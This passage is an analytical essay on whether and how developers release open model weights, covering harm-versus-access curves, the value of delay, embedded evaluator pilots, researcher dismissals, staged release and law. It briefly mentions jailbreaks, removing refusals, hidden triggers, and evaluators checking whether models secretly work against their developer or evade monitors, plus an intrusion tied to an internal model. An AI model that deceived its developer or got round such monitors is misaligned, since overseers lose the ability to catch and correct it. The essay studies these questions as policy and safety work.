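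Where harm falls and then rises as more outsiders gain access, the developer should give deep access only to selected outsiders. In the illustrative model with full repair, total harm was lowest with 230 outsiders and back near its starting level with 1,000. A developer can't release weights to 230 people and expect the number to stay there, as Meta learned from the first LLaMA model. Publishing the weights raises the number of outsiders to its maximum, past the point where harm is lowest.

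When harm rises and then falls as access widens, stopping partway is the worst option. For example, a company might sell a strong hacking model to a few thousand customers after a cursory check. The more capable criminals would probably get access, while most of the people who run hospital networks would still lack it. It would be safer either to limit access to a few well-vetted defenders or to widen it quickly and help everyone patch their systems.

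This last piece of advice is risky because the start of a hump looks like the start of a curve that never turns down. In the earlier table, both had risen above their starting level by the time fifty outsiders had access. A developer who keeps widening access, expecting a decline that never comes, will do more damage than one who stopped halfway. Before going further, the developer would need signs that misuse is levelling off and that defenders are installing patches faster than attackers find new holes. The rate of patching is one of the quantities nobody has published for AI-discovered vulnerabilities.

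### What waiting is worth

Developers often don't know which shape of risk they face. Publication is permanent, which favours waiting. A small calculation with invented numbers shows by how much.

Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring 100 units of benefit over their useful life, 20 of them in the first year. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it does 500 units of harm, all after the first year. Publishing now is worth 100 − 50 = 50 units on average. If the developer could instead wait a year and find out for certain whether the model is dangerous, it would lose the first year's benefit and publish only if the model was safe, which is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72 units on average. Waiting is better, even though publishing now would do more good than harm on average.

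If the developer could recall the weights, it would have no reason to wait. It could publish, collect the first 20 units, and recall the weights if the model turned out to be dangerous, for an average of 92 units. Hosting the model comes close to this, but it loses any benefits that depend on people having their own copies.

The case for waiting weakens if the developer learns less during the year. If its tests would catch only half of dangerous models, waiting is worth about 51 units, hardly more than publishing immediately. This is a realistic worry. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites testimony by the machine-learning professor David Krueger that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Anthropic had conceded in the same month that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help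 a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

The case for waiting is weaker still if a rival may publish an equally capable model at the end of the year, after which nothing the developer does makes any difference. If the rival does publish, the developer who waited has lost 20 units and prevented nothing. With perfect tests, waiting is better only if the chance of a rival release is below about 52%. The chance is probably higher for a model that trails the best open ones, and may be lower for one well ahead of them.

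A withheld model also gets less scrutiny, so the developer may learn very little during the year. Waiting makes most sense if the developer uses the time to give some outsiders access to the model.

Governments face a similar problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed. But developers can go on publishing weights while a government gathers evidence, so a government's delay doesn't prevent that irreversible step the way a developer's does.

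### What gated auditors can do

Gated access is meant to let outsiders examine a model closely without the developer publishing it. Earlier forms of gated access were mostly tests shortly before release. For example, OpenAI gave outside testers secure access to early versions of GPT-5, and they examined its ability to deceive people, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why testing the finished model is not enough. It points out that the intrusion at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside the company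 with the same access as employees.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised something like this. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments with four organisations on 16 November. The table draws on the companies' own descriptions and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

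| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; no payment |
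| Goodfire | The model's internals during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to raw records of the models' reasoning, transcripts of earlier training runs, and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Almost no outsider has had such deep access before. Someone who downloads Kimi K3, by contrast, gets its weights but none of the records of how Moonshot trained it.

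This access is still much less than an employee gets, as Transluce itself says. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who complained that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. By early December, Apollo was also complaining that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", in the words of its head of research, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

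A narrow scope can limit what assessors find more than a small team does. Suppose 30 embedded assessors each have a 5% chance of finding each flaw, five times the chance in the earlier model. They would find about 79% of the flaws, roughly as many as 150 ordinary outsiders would. But if a third of the flaws lie outside the scope agreed with the company, they would find only 52%, and adding more assessors couldn't raise that above 67%.

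The present scope also leaves out most harm from model flaws. OpenAI says these first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use. Nobody in the table is assigned to check whether the model treats job applicants fairly or gives worse medical advice in Farsi. Auditors with gated access may be a good substitute for open weights for finding hidden behaviour, but they don't yet replace public scrutiny for bias at all.

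### Who chooses the auditors and what they may publish

More than a hundred researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) in September. They want companies to use several evaluators with different expertise, and to let them keep full editorial control and disclose the terms of their access. They also say an evaluator shouldn't belong to an AI company, do significant other business with it, or accept payment that depends on the findings.

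The pilots meet some of these conditions. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which pays only for computing, equipment and workspace. Goodfire meets the conditions less clearly. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, and he thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. One of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025, so it may not meet the condition about other business.

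In every case the company chose the organisations. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff and decides on any request for further access. A company has good reason to screen people who will see its secrets. But screening also lets it avoid awkward critics, and evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. Transluce has partly guarded against this by planning to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

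The terms restrict Apollo most when it publishes. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it can't do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its own limits in this way as essential.

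Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. IM1, the main model behind the Hugging Face intrusion, was one of these. If Transluce had been working under these terms last summer and had found something wrong with IM1, it could have told OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. It could not have told Hugging Face. In terms of the five premises, an outsider would have found the flaw and reported it to someone who could act, and the outcome would have depended on whether they acted.

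### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October, three weeks after the Forum's letter, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI called it a breach of trust. It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

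The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no fuller explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. All three feared that the way the company had talked about their dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

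Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages. The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to, because someone can break a rule about confidential material while doing the work he was hired to do. For gated access, the effect on other employees may matter more than which account is right. An employee who has seen a colleague lose his job after talking to an evaluator, without knowing which remark was the mistake, will probably tell evaluators less.

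The November pilots at least made the rules more explicit. Apollo's staff can talk freely to employees on an approved list, but must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with others who approach them. This protects people on the list but does little for someone who isn't on it and wants to report a problem without the company knowing.

### What a staged release can teach

In a staged release, a developer delays publishing the full model and tries to learn something in the meantime. The best-known example is OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model that is tiny by today's standards. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news. It then released two larger versions, followed by the full model with 1.5 billion parameters in November, 264 days after the announcement.

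OpenAI used the time fairly well. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's articles. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so withholding it did very little to protect readers. Other researchers fine-tuned the model on extremist writing to test what it would produce, and OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. But by August two researchers from Brown University had published a replication of the full model, so for about the last ten weeks OpenAI was withholding something people could already get.

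Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model as a hosted service. For part of that time it had stopped accepting new subscribers, which limited how many people could even try the model. The table compares both periods with the time that other outside work took or is due to take.

| Outside work | Time | Within 11 days? | Within 264 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 | About 2 days from launch | Yes | Yes |
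| CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 | 22 days from release | No | Yes |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | 6 weeks | No | Yes |
| IBM's repair after *Gender Shades* | 66 days | No | Yes |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | 4 months | No | Yes |
| Thiel's discovery of abuse images in LAION-5B | More than a year from publication | No | No |

Eleven days is enough to find a jailbreak but hardly enough for one government institute to look at the model. It is also too short to reliably notice rare misuse. If the developer detected one serious incident every 100 days on average, it would have about a 10% chance of detecting any in 11 days and a 93% chance in 264 days, so finding none in 11 days would be almost no evidence that serious misuse won't occur.

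A hosted stage also shows the developer only how people use a model with filters and intact refusals, when its real worry is what they will do with a copy that has neither. The developer can narrow this gap by adding a stage of hosted fine-tuning and watching what customers try to train the model to do. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) suggests this option, along with monitored access and vetting defenders. It also warns that the stages have to move quickly, because what defenders learn from one model soon goes out of date.

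Releasing a model in stages is useful only if some result would stop the next stage. A developer that has promised customers the weights on a certain date will find it hard to withhold them because of a bad test result.

### Where developers disagree

The success of Kimi K3 brought the argument over open weights to Washington in July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the government not to restrict open weights. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), begins with the success of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Open-source software did succeed in this way, but published weights differ from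 published code in ways that favour attackers.

Amodei did not sign. In a post for Anthropic, he said he had never wanted a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that a ban on American companies using Chinese models would be pointless because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants governments to require that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He rejected the signatories' view that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he expects it to help attackers more, because they might quickly make a virus from widely available materials, while a defence takes years.

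Each side can point to the other's interests. Nvidia sells processors to whoever runs a model. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including administration adviser David Sacks, fear regulatory capture, in which safety rules mostly protect the largest companies from competitors. The Next Web adds that Anthropic itself used the argument about substitutes in June, when it protested the export controls on Fable 5. This isn't quite inconsistent, because whether a substitute exists is a factual question about each ability, and there may be one for a few minor software flaws but not for a virus.

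Thinking Machines takes a position between the two, proposing that a developer choose, at each step, the most open option the evidence supports, and reconsider as defences improve. Before publishing its model Inkling, the company ran internal tests, commissioned four outside organisations, and fine-tuned the model to bring out its most harmful abilities. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. This was a fairly easy case because Inkling wasn't among the most capable models, and the company hasn't yet had to apply its rule to one that was.

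The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Zhipu (Z.AI) published in November, is more specific. It sorts models into three zones: green (the developer can publish the weights), yellow (release should be restricted or staged) and red (the developer suspends release). Because a developer can't choose who uses open weights, the framework puts an open model in a higher zone than a closed one of the same ability. It also lets the threshold depend on how well a society could withstand the harm. This is sensible for a hosted service in one country, but published weights reach every country at once, so the threshold would have to suit the least prepared one. The framework cites Zhipu's own two-week delay of GLM-5.3 as an example of structured release, although Zhipu published the weights when the delay ended.

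All of these positions except the letter's explicitly include testing before release, and even the letter's signatories mostly test their own models. The positions differ on what to do when the tests are inconclusive, as they often are. Thinking Machines' rule would keep a model closed until there is evidence for opening it. The signatories would leave the choice to developers. Amodei says testing should decide, but tests that can show danger but not safety won't settle many of the hard cases.

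### What the law does

The US government's most detailed advice on open weights dates from July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended against restricting them for the time being. It wanted the government to collect evidence about risks, evaluate it, and be ready to act. That was reasonable when the best open models were well below the dangerous thresholds. The plan is weak on when to act because, as Zhang notes, official bodies recognise restriction as one of the strongest safeguards available, but nobody has clearly said when to use it.

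The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of openly licensed models from most of its documentation duties. The exemption doesn't apply if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models have to evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft, whether or not they publish the weights. Two of these duties fit open weights badly. Protecting weights from theft is pointless once they are published, and a developer can't report incidents that happen on computers it has no way to monitor.

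Someone who modifies a model can become legally responsible for it, but only if the change is significant. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a third of the original training compute as the usual threshold. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the people who do it would normally fall below the threshold.

*The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026 by the newsletter Transformer, describes the three main AI proposals in the US Congress at the start of that month, none of them law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The regulator could block a hosted model at any time, as the shutdown of Fable 5 showed, but could block an open-weight model effectively only before its weights were published. The timing of review therefore matters more than the power itself. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR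 Act would require approval before release, when a refusal can still stop an open model. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Someone would then have to decide whether a developer is liable for a copy that a stranger has retrained, which the Concordia and Zhipu framework leaves open.

No American or European law can recall a file from a server in another country. Since Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, Amodei is probably right that testing would have to be international to work.

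### A release review worked through

Suppose a company has trained a text model and wants to publish the weights. Reviewers compare publishing with offering the model only as a hosted service, and score each harm from −2 (publishing would clearly reduce it) to +2 (publishing would clearly increase it). They also record how confident they are. The test results in this example are invented, and sexual deepfakes are omitted because the model doesn't make images.

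| Harm | What the tests found | Score | Confidence | What would reopen the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring bias | A gap of 8 points, which outsiders could repair with the weights | −2 | High | The company makes the repair itself |
| Hidden behaviour | Gated auditors found none, but had only six weeks | −1 | Low | Someone finds a trigger |
| Jailbreaks | Attacks computed on the model also work on two closed models | +1 | Medium | The closed models' filters stop the attacks |
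| Cyberattacks | About level with existing open models | 0 | Medium | Fine-tuning makes it much better at building exploits |
| Biological weapons | After hostile fine-tuning, clearly better than any open model at correcting unpublished laboratory procedures | +1 | Low | A version trained on filtered data loses the advantage |

The reviewers shouldn't add up the scores, even though the total of −1 seems to favour publication, because these harms have no common unit. A better rule is that a positive score keeps the weights private if the harm could kill many people and the reviewers' confidence is low. They should write this rule down before seeing any results. Under it, the biology score is enough to keep the weights private.

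The biology score depends heavily on who the reviewers imagine misusing the model. Zhang proposes describing this attacker in advance, as medical researchers register a trial's plan before running it, and lists six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment and other infrastructure, money, and time. These reviewers assumed a trained biologist with two helpers, an ordinary laboratory, a million dollars and a year. For a lone beginner with a month, the same test results might have justified a score of 0. If the reviewers hadn't described the attacker first, they could have picked whichever one gave the answer the company wanted.

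Keeping the weights private has a drawback in the first row of the table, which the reviewers can reduce by attaching conditions. The company must open the hosted model to everyone, including people who audit hiring software. It must let selected researchers edit the activations on its own servers and, within 60 days, either adopt any repair that passes an agreed test or explain publicly why not. It must also give a second group of auditors longer to look for hidden behaviour, and publish the scores so that others can dispute them.

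Three months later a rival publishes an open model. The reviewers give it the same hostile fine-tuning and find that it does equally well on the biology test. If it is a substitute for the same attacker, withholding the company's model protects hardly anyone, so the biology score drops to 0 and the benefit to job applicants starts to count. The reviewers also compare both models with a fixed baseline, such as the open models of January 2025, and report that the total risk has risen even though the company's model accounts for a smaller share. If the rival's model is weak at a step where the company's is strong, the biology score doesn't change.

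New evidence can also count against the model. The Concordia and Zhipu framework recommends testing again after any material change to a model's training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. So if the company gives its hosted model a search engine, the reviewers should repeat the biology test.

Once the company publishes the weights, it cannot undo the release, whatever anyone discovers later. The findings in the last column of the table are then useful only for the next model and for warning people about this one, so the reviewers should look for them while the weights are still private.
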